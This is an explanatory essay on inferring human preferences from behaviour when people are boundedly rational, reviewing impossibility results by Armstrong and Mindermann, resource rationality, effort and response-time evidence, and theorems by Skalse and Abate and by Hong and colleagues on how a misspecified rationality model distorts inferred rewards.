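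The greedy method would make her better off but no easier to understand. All her fields are alike, yet she would sow the common crop in the first and the special crop in the rest. Camara notes that greedy choices look like those of someone with a strict order of priorities, for whom each decision matters vastly more than the next. A learner that assumes exact maximisation could therefore infer that the farmer cares far more about her first field than the others. If she had started with the last field, the learner could have inferred the same about that one.

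Other good methods would be even harder to fit. Each year, the farmer could make both a field-by-field plan and a greedy plan and follow the better one. She would never do worse than with either method alone, but her values would seem to change from year to year. Camara also describes a method that makes some choices at random. For someone who cares only about her single largest payoff, it guarantees about 63% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for the greedy method. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would model this randomness as error, although it is part of a good strategy.

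A learner that knew the farmer was using the greedy method could explain her choices without assuming any special attachment to the first field. It would infer that she valued the total harvest and valued extra produce less the more she had. But the same choices also fit a farmer who maximises exactly and cares most about her first field.

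## Whether a limit on thinking can separate preferences from mistakes

The farmer's choices fit two accounts of what she wants. Far more accounts become possible when an observer doesn't know how rational a person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is consistent with any set of preferences, given a suitable model of the person's rationality. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when several fit, does not lead to the sensible one.

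The observer knows the person's complete policy, so he can predict what she would do in any situation. He only has to split that policy into a reward function and a rationality model.

### Any behaviour fits any wants

If a woman always walks to the nearest remaining shop, her behavior is compatible with any reward function, even one on which she loves long walks and hates bread. This is because a rationality model can be defined by the rule "whatever a person wants, she walks to the nearest remaining shop". Applied to any reward function, this model produces exactly what she does. The same construction works for every policy and every reward function, which completes the proof.

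When a person is perfectly rational, her behavior leaves milder ambiguities about her preferences, and an observer can settle the ones that matter by watching her in enough different environments. More environments don't help here, where the person may make mistakes, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

An assistant also has no plan that is safe under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function. Suppose the best plan under one reward function scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the assistant's plan scores 70. If the person has that reward function, the loss is 30. If she wants the exact opposite, the plan that scored 0 is the best one and the loss is 70. The two losses add up to 100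 whatever the assistant's plan scores, so at least one of them must be 50 or more.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then describe three absurd explanations, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy:

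| Explanation | How she chooses | Reward for what she does | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser | Takes the act with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Perfect anti-chooser | Takes the act with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent chooser | Does the same things whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that held any of these three beliefs about the woman would be useless or harmful. If it believed she was a perfect chooser, it would never suggest a shorter route, because it would assume she already gets everything she wants. If it believed she was an anti-chooser, it would try to stop her from doing whatever she now does. If it believed she was indifferent, it would regard all outcomes as equally good.

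The proof that these explanations are simple compares them with the shortest possible explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Adding the instruction "apply the rationality model to the reward function" turns any explanation of her behaviour into a program that reproduces it. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The absurd explanations need only the original program and a short addition, such as "give one point for doing what this program does". If the addition takes 200 bits, they are at most 300 bits longer than the shortest possible explanation.

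Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much longer than a program that only reproduces it, because the explanation must also specify which acts are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program can reproduce this behaviour by outputting the prices people offer, but a sensible explanation must also include what they would have offered without the bias. People also disagree about how to explain behaviour. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

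This part of the argument is a conjecture and may be wrong. A person's behaviour is complicated partly because her wants and limitations are complicated. The shortest program for her behaviour might therefore work by representing both, in which case the sensible explanation would also be the simplest. If it were a few hundred bits shorter than the alternatives, that would be decisive, because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit.

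But simplicity would still not distinguish a preference from its opposite. For any explanation, someone can reverse the reward function and then reverse the rationality model to compensate. A program that picks the route with the least walking could describe a woman who dislikes walking and is good at avoiding it or one who loves walking and is very bad at getting any, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

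### Testing the absurd explanations against limits on thinking

Armstrong and Mindermann do not apply the tractable cognition thesis to these explanations, but the answers follow from its definition.

If human thinking is tractable, some fast method produces the woman's behaviour, because her brain uses one. The indifferent chooser runs that method. The perfect chooser finds the act with the highest reward by checking whether each available act is the one the method would choose. With 20 shops left to visit, she runs the method 20 times. The anti-chooser does the same. All three take polynomial time, so requiring human thinking to be tractable doesn't exclude any of them.

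A perfect chooser passes this test, though "she picks the best salad" failed it, because here the modeller can choose the diner's tastes. The earlier model had to find the best of a billion salads whatever her tastes were. Now the modeller can describe her as going through the 30 ingredients one at a time and getting a point whenever her decision to take or leave one matches what she actually does. She needs at most 60 checks and never has to compare whole salads. This way of choosing would work badly for many other reward functions, but it is perfect for this one.

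Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar result when they penalise slow explanations as well as long ones. The indifferent chooser is as fast as the program that produces the behaviour. The other two are slower because they check every act, but they can avoid this with a short routine that recognises a reward function of the form "one point for doing what this program does" and runs the program once.

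Resource rationality is more demanding. It excludes the anti-chooser, who could raise her reward from −1 to 0 by doing almost anything else, with no extra thought. It also excludes the indifferent chooser as a general account of people, since anyone who ignores rewards will usually do worse than someone who considers them briefly. It still allows one variant, in which the woman really wants nothing and her best strategy is therefore whichever takes the least thinking. An observer can refute this only by seeing her think more than she needs to, for instance if she compares two routes when she could have set off at random.

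The modeller can also still describe her as a perfect chooser. If she gets one point for each act she actually takes and loses 0.1 for deciding, she gains 0.9 every time. A quicker strategy that occasionally led to a different act might still score higher, but the modeller can rule that out by assuming that she loses even less for thinking.

A learner also has to restrict the reward function to exclude the perfect chooser. It might assume that the woman cares only about how far she walks and what she brings home. The reward function then can't give her a point for visiting the baker first merely because that is what she does. But the restriction also excludes some things people really want. She may visit the baker first because she promised to, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that reward functions defined on single states and actions already have trouble expressing a desire to keep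 a promise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a case similar to the perfect chooser. Someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, and a utility function assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence. They suggest applying resource rationality to preferences too, so that utility functions that are intractable to maximise become less plausible. This would not rule out the absurd function in their example, because buying ten apples and then two oranges is a very easy way to maximise it.

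### An assumption about people

The resource-rational prior that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose removes the anti-chooser and most versions of the indifferent chooser. This is entirely because it assumes that people try to get what they want, and the limits on thinking contribute nothing. The old assumption of perfect choice removes the same two explanations, as does Boltzmann rationality when β is above zero. The advantage of including limits is that a learner can attribute some of a person's odd choices to a shortage of thinking, when it would otherwise have to attribute them to odd wants or to chance.

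Experiments cannot easily confirm this assumption. In the bus game, people adjusted their predictions more when errors lost them points. That supports resource rationality if they wanted points, but people who wanted to lose points and were very bad at it would have behaved the same way. Everyone rightly dismisses this possibility, but for reasons that don't come from the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. It concerns which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no amount of observation can supply it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues openly rely on one. They say resource rationality has "normative appeal" because it is an attempt to make sense of people as rational creatures, whereas a preference for simplicity selects only the simplest mechanism that would produce their behaviour.

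Armstrong and Mindermann were sceptical of resource rationality. They thought it might recast many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved, but they expected this to be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals roughly match evolution's. This is a good objection to any attempt to infer people's strategies from what would have helped their ancestors reproduce. It doesn't apply to Lieder and Griffiths's formula, which uses the person's own utility function, but an observer trying to infer preferences doesn't yet know that function.

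### Where the assumption might come from

Paul Christiano poses a related puzzle that he calls the easy goal inference problem. An observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is easy only in that the observer has these advantages. Christiano regards it as wide open, and thinks it would be very hard even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

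Better prediction does not separate a person's preferences from her mistakes. A perfect predictive model of her lets a machine do exactly what she would do, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, the machine has to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard, so Christiano calls the model of her mistakes "the main affair". A simple error model works for driving from one place to another, because people are close enough to rational when they do it. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

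A limit on a person's thinking can provide part of a model of their errors. If a woman walks 11 kilometres when 9 would do, and finding the shorter route would have taken more thought than she could manage, a mistake is a plausible explanation. The limit doesn't show that she made a mistake, since she may have chosen the longer route to see the baker first.

An observer might learn more by examining how a person reaches her decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob could hold only one hand that beats it, but he has been playing very confidently. She stays in the game. Perhaps she wants his money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Both explanations fit her decision to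 stay in, but they imply opposite rewards.

Alice's calculations would differ, however. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above 50%. If she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below 50%. The impossibility result concerns only what people do, so evidence about how they do it might still help. Theories of how people save mental effort could help to find such evidence. But the observer would need to know which activity in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning, and the activity itself does not show what it represents.

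People seem to interpret one another well enough without any of this. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong explains this by arguing that "she prefers A" is an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Humans evolved a capacity for empathy that they apply to one another in much the same way, so the interpretation feels like an observation. A superintelligent AI without this capacity could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view "It would not be wrong."

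On this view, the assumptions people share when they interpret one another partly define a person's values. Armstrong is fairly optimistic that an AI system could adopt those assumptions, which would settle what observation leaves open. But the system would first have to learn them from what people do and say, where the same ambiguity arises. It would also have to allow for cases where everyone misreads someone.

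*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises the further difficulty that an AI trained only to predict people will tend to describe them in more detail than they use to express their values. For example, a person who says she wants to stay healthy is not asking for each of her cells to keep doing what it does now. With better technology, she might be happy to replace some of them.

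### Caring little or finding thinking costly

Even if a learner assumes that people pursue their rewards and that those rewards concern ordinary things such as money and housing, it will still have trouble telling why someone stops thinking early. The person may care little about the outcome or find thinking effortful.

Ann and Bea are each looking for a flat. Every hour spent comparing flats leads to a better choice, but by less each time:

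| Hour | Gain in quality (points) | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $40 | $160 |
| 2 | 20 | $20 | $80 |
| 3 | 10 | $10 | $40 |
| 4 | 5 | $5 | $20 |

Bea cares four times as much as Ann about the quality of her flat, but an hour of thinking is also four times as bad for her, equivalent to losing $60 rather than $15. Both women therefore stop after two hours. An observer who assumes that an hour of thinking is as bad as losing $15 for everyone will conclude that a point of quality is worth between $0.75 and $1.50 to Bea, when it is worth $4.

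This error matters when someone else can do the thinking. If the gains keep halving, the best flat is 20 points better than the one each woman took. Paying an agent $50 to find it would be worthwhile for Bea, who values the improvement at $80, but not for Ann, who values it at $20.

### What raising the stakes can reveal

One way to tell the women apart is to offer each a bonus of $1 per point of quality. A third hour is now worth $20 to Ann, so she keeps looking. It is worth $50 to Bea but costs her $60, so she still stops after two hours.

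*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this kind of inference more generally. A learner watches one decision-maker choose when to stop gathering evidence in several environments, then tests whether her choices are consistent with optimal stopping and, if they are, estimates what each kind of wrong decision costs her. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out the same approach and assumes that the cost of continuing is the same in every environment. If thinking were harder for her in some environments than in others, the estimates could be wrong.

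The bonus shows how Bea trades thinking and housing against money, but not whether she finds thinking unusually unpleasant or just cares less about money. A third woman might share Ann's taste in flats and dislike of thinking, but care only a quarter as much about a dollar. She would behave exactly like Bea, with or without the bonus. The agent would be worth $50 to either of them, so the difference doesn't matter for that decision. It would matter to someone with one free hour who had to decide which woman needed help more.

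Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2018), in *Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance*, studied this problem for mental effort. In their model, a person chooses the amount of effort u that maximises

P(u)·(v·R + b) − C(u)

where P(u) is her chance of answering correctly, R is the prize, v is how much she cares about money, b is how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and C(u) is what the effort costs her. Doubling v, b and C doubles the whole expression, so the best amount of effort stays the same for every prize. No series of prizes can therefore distinguish a person who finds effort costly from one who cares little about rewards.

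Musslick and colleagues simulated people who differed in how much they disliked effort, and varied the prize from nothing to a dollar in one-cent steps. When the researchers supplied the correct values for everything else, they estimated this dislike almost exactly. With wrong values, they were sometimes wrong about which of two people disliked effort more. Differences in practice, which affect how much effort a task needs, were especially troublesome and could even make the estimates for two tasks correlate when the true values were unrelated. The researchers recommend measuring these other factors separately, or training people until they are about equally practised.

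Real people may also fail because they don't know how to solve the problem. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get systematically wrong. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people's estimates are far too high. Some students could win up to $1.30 and others up to $130, more than a typical month's income for them.

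With the larger prize, a month's income, students took about 40% longer, but their error rate did not change detectably in five of the six tasks. They did slightly better on the sixth, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Even with the larger prize, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task.

The students cared about the money, since they worked longer for it, so indifference does not explain most of their errors. The effort of thinking doesn't explain them well either, because extra thinking barely helped. Enke and colleagues suggest that many students lacked the right way of looking at the problems. The researchers could recognise the errors because every problem had a correct answer, which an observer inferring preferences doesn't have. If a person makes the same choice even when a month's income is at stake, the observer may well take it for a firm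 preference when it is a mistake the person doesn't know how to avoid.

### What time can reveal

Suppose a free afternoon halves the cost of an hour's thinking, to $7.50 for Ann and $30 for Bea. Each now finds a third hour worthwhile but not a fourth, so they still behave identically. Making them both keep looking until they had found the best flat would show which flat each prefers on reflection, but not how much better she thinks it is than the one she first chose.

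The time people choose to take can be more informative. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend who immediately picks a film over a hike, but hesitates before picking a film over a museum. She probably prefers the museum to the hike, though she never compares the two. Participants in the paper's experiments drew this kind of conclusion, and inferred less from response times when they knew the person was choosing carelessly.

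The model behind these predictions, the drift diffusion model, describes a choice as a build-up of noisy evidence for one option over the other. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold, which is higher for careful people. The average speed of the build-up is β(u₁ − u₂), where u₁ − u₂ is the gap in value between the options and β is the person's sensitivity to that gap. Suppose a careless person has a speed of 1 and a threshold of 1, while a careful person has a speed of 0.5 and a threshold of 2. With a standard amount of noise, both choose the better option about 88% of the time, but the careful person takes four times as long. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell that their speeds differed. An observer who also saw their response times could, but still could not tell whether the careless person had a stronger preference or was more sensitive to the gap,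 because doubling the sensitivity and halving the gap leaves the speed unchanged.

Response times can also correct a wrong conclusion about which option a person prefers. If the random part of her choices is skewed, she may choose x more often than y without preferring x. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times often reveal which option she prefers, provided that larger gaps in value lead to faster choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) relies on the same assumption to train reward models, treating quicker judgments as a sign of stronger preferences. But this assumption about how people think can fail. Someone who finds a comparison too tiring may give up and answer at once.

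## Theorems on the error caused by a wrong rationality model

Any assumption a learner makes about how people think will sometimes be wrong for some people. How much this matters depends on how far a small error in the rationality model can distort the preferences the learner infers.

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, 2017) gives some early informal examples of large effects. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes she knew this may infer that she wanted a walk. In another, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models him as enjoying boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that has his goal right, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, might predict only 98. The data would then favour the first learner,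 although it is badly wrong about what he wants and would predict that he keeps doing the boring work even after a shortcut appeared.

They also simulated a case in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. One learner assumed that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, it attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to its starting point. A second learner allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate effort, and it never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

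### When an inferred reward function is close enough

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the question precise. A person has a true reward function R\* and chooses according to a rationality model g. The learner assumes a different model, f. With unlimited observations, it settles on a reward function R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R\*)

This means that R′, run through the wrong model, reproduces her behaviour exactly. Skalse and Abate ask whether R′ is equivalent to R\* under two standards. The weaker requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

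Suppose a woman values a Thai restaurant at 10, an Italian one at 9 and a burger bar at 0, and the learner infers 10, 0 and 9. These inferred values meet the weaker standard because the Thai restaurant still comes first. But if it is shut, an assistant relying on them will take her to the burger bar. The stronger standard rules out this error. It also covers random policies, such as tossing a coin between two restaurants, so for a single choice the inferred values must equal the true values multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

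The assumed model f is robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are equivalent too, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g are different.

These conditions must hold for every reward function the person might have, so a single exception, however strange, makes a model count as not robust.

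### What each rationality model tolerates

A learner that assumes optimal choice takes whatever the woman does to be best for her, so a single mistake by her makes it wrong. Even if she is perfectly rational, the learner fails the stronger standard except in the simplest case, one situation with two options, because her always going to the Thai restaurant doesn't show how she ranks the other two restaurants.

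Assuming Boltzmann rationality works better. A learner that assumes it meets the weaker standard as long as she takes every option some of the time and the best one most often, with ties taken equally often. Suppose she goes to the Thai restaurant half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. The learner correctly infers that she likes Thai food best, but also infers, perhaps wrongly, that she likes the other two equally. To meet the stronger standard, the learner can be wrong only about β. If her β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers gaps in value twice as large as the real ones but gets the order right.

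Choosing the best option more often than any other is a hard condition to meet for someone with limited time to think. The person who packs the radio instead of the clock and the vase does not meet it. No fast shortcut is known that meets it for errands of every length. If her shortcut were fast and always produced the shortest route clearly more often than any other, anyone could run it repeatedly, take the most frequent answer, and so solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

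In the third standard model, causal entropy maximisation, a person maximises her reward plus α times the entropy of her choices, which measures how evenly she spreads them. This roughly represents someone who avoids plans that a single slip would ruin, such as a fast train journey with several tight connections. It can also make her favour an option that isn't the best. Suppose one bakery sells a single cake worth 1 to her and another sells ten different cakes worth 0.9 each. If α is 1 and she doesn't discount the future, she goes to the second bakery about 90% of the time because it offers more choices. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would go there only about 48% of the time. Under the stronger standard, the only error that causal entropy maximisation tolerates is a wrong α.

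The two models tolerate the same kind of mistake, one about the overall scale of a person's wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to expect this of other models too. Suppose that slight changes in her wants only ever change her behaviour slightly, and that halving all her wants never changes it. Repeated halving brings her wants towards zero while her behaviour stays the same, so whatever she wants, she must behave like someone who wants nothing. A useful model in which behaviour varies smoothly with wants must therefore let their scale affect behaviour in at least some cases.

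### A slightly wrong discount rate

Most models of choice over time include a discount rate γ, a number below 1 by which people multiply a reward for each step they wait for it. None of the three standard models is robust to a wrong γ, even under the weaker standard.

For example, a woman can stay at home, which is worth 0, or take a trip that gives her one reward now and another a step later. She chooses the trip 73% of the time, so with β = 1 it is worth 1 to her. Her γ is 0.95, but the learner assumes 0.90. All of the following rewards fit what it sees:

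| Reward now | Reward one step later | Value of the trip at γ = 0.90 | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −89 | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| 91 | −100 | 1 | −4 |

If the learner chooses the last row and an assistant then applies the woman's own discount rate, the assistant will advise her to stay at home. Making the assistant use 0.90 fixes this case but causes errors in others, because her true rewards could also be large numbers that nearly cancel at 0.95 but not at 0.90.

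The difficulty comes from potential shaping, the reinforcement learning term for moving reward from one step to another at exactly the rate that leaves every decision unchanged. If the learner has the wrong rate, the reward added at one step no longer cancels the reward removed at the other. The closer the learner's rate is to the correct one, the larger these rewards must be to change a decision. To turn a trip worth 1 into one she should avoid, the later penalty must be more than 20 if the rates are 0.90 and 0.95, and more than 1,000 if they are 0.949 and 0.95. Skalse and Abate note that the problem can disappear if the learner knows that only one step carries any reward, because no other reward can then offset it.

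### A slightly wrong picture of the environment

A learner can also be wrong about what happens when a person acts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the example of a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. These two reward functions fit their description:

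| Movement | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, a step to the right earns 1 on average under either reward function, a step to the left loses 1, and a step up or down earns nothing, so a person would behave the same way with either. On a dry grid, where every step goes where she intends, she would go right under the first function and left under the second. A learner that watches her slip but assumes the grid is dry cannot determine which function she has. If the grid dried out later, even a learner with a correct model could not determine which direction she would prefer.

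A mistake about the result of one action in one place is enough to remove the guarantee. People who plan with a simplified picture of the world will often make such mistakes. The woman walking to the station made one when she left out of her plan the roadworks that the observer could see.

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate could determine only whether two reward functions were equivalent. The 2024 papers show that a nearly correct discount rate or model of the environment might not lead to nearly correct conclusions, although Skalse and Abate had presumed it would.

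### How large the error can be

Skalse and Abate measure the size of an error with a distance called STARC. To compute it, they remove differences between the two reward functions that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scale each reward function to length 1, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions, which are at right angles once scaled, are about 0.71 apart. The STARC distance is small if and only if using one reward function in place of the other causes a small worst-case loss, relative to the gap in value between the best and worst policies.

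For the single choice of restaurant, the first step simplifies to subtracting the average. The distance from the true values (10, 9, 0) is then about 0.21 for (10, 5, 0), about 0.82 for (10, 0, 9) and exactly 1 for (0, 1, 10).

For Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, there is an exact condition for keeping the error at or below ε. The person must behave as the assumed model predicts for some reward function within ε of her own. In other words, her biases are harmless if they make her look like someone with nearly the same wants. This covers every possible bias, but it is close to a restatement of the question, and Skalse and Abate themselves call it opaque. Their results on particular mistakes are easier to apply:

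| Small mistake in the model | Conditions | Guarantees that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probabilities slightly wrong | Behaviour varies continuously with the reward function | Any error limit below 1 |
| Discount rate slightly wrong | Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, and actions affect what happens next | Any error limit below 0.5 |
| Effects of an action slightly wrong | Behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action, not on how reward is spread over its possible results | Any error limit below 0.5 |

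The result on choice probabilities follows from a more general theorem. A model limits the error from small changes in behaviour exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. Boltzmann rationality does not meet this condition. A woman who values A over B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and if she values B over A by 0.01, she chooses A 49.75% of the time. A bias of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, which gives a STARC distance of 1.

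This woman hardly cares which option she gets. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their simplest example involves values close to zero, but they prove that setting a minimum size for the reward function does not remove the problem. Values of 100.01 and 100 are large, but their order is just as easy to reverse. It would help if the learner knew that the gap between her values was at least 1. She would then choose the better option at least 73% of the time, and a difference of half a percentage point would not matter. With three or more options, the gaps would also need a maximum, because someone who almost always takes her favourite reveals very little about her preferences among the rest.

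### A bias built to mislead the learner

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic theorem and a reassuring one. The paper represents what a person wants as one or more numbers, θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the observed choices most likely. It measures the error in the learner's rationality model by a divergence, D, which is how strongly, on average, one of the person's choices favours the true model over the learner's.

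The pessimistic theorem is easiest to see in the paper's example, where a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, such as the setting of a dial. A person with θ near 1 prefers high settings, and a person with θ near 0 prefers low ones. The learner sees a single choice, the setting 1, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but people with very low θ are a billion times more likely than the learner thinks to choose a setting in a tiny region around 1. If that region is a trillionth wide, such a person picks a setting from it less than once in a thousand choices. Her behaviour is therefore very close to what the learner assumes, yet the learner's conclusion is almost as wrong as possible.

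The general construction works for any set of observations if actions can vary continuously. It adds a narrow spike of probability around each observed action. The model's error can be arbitrarily small at every θ and in every situation. Hong and colleagues say that the squared error in θ can still be more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidates. This is slightly too strong, since no candidate is that far from an estimate in the middle of the range. A squared error of about a quarter of that largest squared distance is always possible, so the error can be arbitrarily large if θ is unbounded.

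Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the actions the learner saw. Those actions are individually the most likely, but they are not typical of what the person does.

### When the error stays in proportion

The reassuring theorem assumes that one θ fits the data best and that the fit gets worse fast enough on either side of it. The technical name for the second assumption is strong log-concavity, and a number c measures how fast the fit worsens. Then

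average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

The average is over the sets of choices that the learner might have seen, and D covers the situations the person actually meets.

With unlimited data, the learner's model at the true θ fits worse than a perfect model by exactly D, so the best-fitting θ, which the learner picks, can fit better than the true one by at most D. Moving a distance d away from the best-fitting θ worsens the fit by at least (c/2)·d², so d² is at most 2D/c. This argument requires strong log-concavity only of the learner's own model, which its designers can check. Hong and colleagues assume it for the person's true behaviour as well.

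Suppose a woman values A over B by 1. With β = 1, the learner's model predicts that she will choose A 73% of the time, but because of a bias she chooses it only 70% of the time. D is then about 0.0024. If the learner considers only gaps between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, so its error is at most 0.21. It infers a gap of 0.85, an error of 0.15. Because the bound applies to the squared error, improving the model until D is a quarter as large only halves the largest possible error.

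Hong and colleagues also show that D itself grows at most in proportion to the size of a mistake about the discount rate or the environment. These bounds are very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.95, the bound on D is 100, while a learner that assumed she acts completely at random would have a D of at most 1.6.

Strong log-concavity also fails in some simple cases. It requires that if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A learner who sees someone go up cannot tell whether θ is high or low.

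### Tests with simulated and human behaviour

Hong and colleagues tested more natural biases by simulating people crossing three grids of 32 squares. The people could go to a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer stop worth 1, and 30% of their moves went in an unintended direction. The learner chose its estimate of the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour produced small errors in the inferred value.

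The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer which of 32 possible horizontal positions the pad was in, using 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

Finally, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The error in the inferred position shrank as the share of the human policy in the mixture grew.

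These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy because the learner had to find only one number, within a known range, so no large rewards could cancel one another out. In the human test, each model was also a step along a straight path to the right answer. Psychologists improving a model of human thinking have no such path, and correcting one bias might expose the effect of another.

### Why the theorems seem to disagree

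Skalse and Abate find that a tiny mistake about the discount rate can ruin the inference, while Hong and colleagues find that its effect is proportionate. Both results are correct, because they make different assumptions:

| | Worst-case theorems on the discount rate and environment | Proportional bound |
|---|---|---|
| Possible wants | Every reward function | A family in which one member fits best |
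| Guarantee required | For every reward function | On average over possible data |
| Measure of error | Difference in how policies rank | Squared distance between parameters |
| Effect of a wrong β | None | Counts as an error |

Most of the disagreement about the discount rate arises because the papers allow different reward functions. Rewards of 1 and 0 for the trip predict the same behaviour as rewards of 91 and −100, and so does every pair on the line between them. The fit is therefore flat along that line, and c is zero. Strong log-concavity excludes exactly the reward functions that Skalse and Abate use in their proof. They object that real data rarely single out one reward function and that Hong and colleagues do not show how often strong log-concavity holds.

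The theorems reach different conclusions about small biases because they use different measures of error. Mistaking a preference of 0.01 for A for a preference of 0.01 for B gives a squared error of only 0.0004, but a STARC distance of 1, the maximum. For an assistant that makes only this choice for the woman, squared error is the better guide, since the mistake leaves her only 0.01 worse off. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small errors in θ, and that they cannot bound how badly a system will perform without knowing where it will operate.

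Neither group estimates how often large errors occur. *Supervised Reward Inference* overstates Skalse and Abate's result by saying that a wrong model "almost always produces incorrect reward functions". They show that it can do so for some reward functions.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) tries to avoid choosing a rationality model by learning the link between behaviour and rewards from examples, however irrational the behaviour. But this requires examples of people whose rewards are already known.

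*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the standard kind of model and assumes that a person's behaviour fits a reward function close to her own. It proves that the inferred rewards work as well in new settings as her own behaviour does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. A wrong β again only rescales the rewards. The assumption closely resembles Skalse and Abate's exact condition for a small error, so the theorem is useful only for biases already known to satisfy the assumption.

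*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the earlier theorems' assumption that a person's policy stays the same while the learner watches. It infers rewards from someone who is still working out what to do and does not require her to be noisily optimal.

### Could a limited mind produce the worst cases?

The biases in these proofs look contrived, so perhaps no human mind could have them. If so, limits on computation would narrow the range of errors that a learner has to guard against.

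A limit on computation doesn't rule out this worst case, because the biases are easy to compute. The person with the dial only has to remember one setting. A limit on precision does rule it out, because no hand is steady enough to hit a target a trillionth wide, so she couldn't follow her quirk. If her hand spread each choice over a wider region, a quirk strong enough to make that setting her most likely choice would affect a noticeable share of her choices, and her behaviour would no longer be close to the learner's model.

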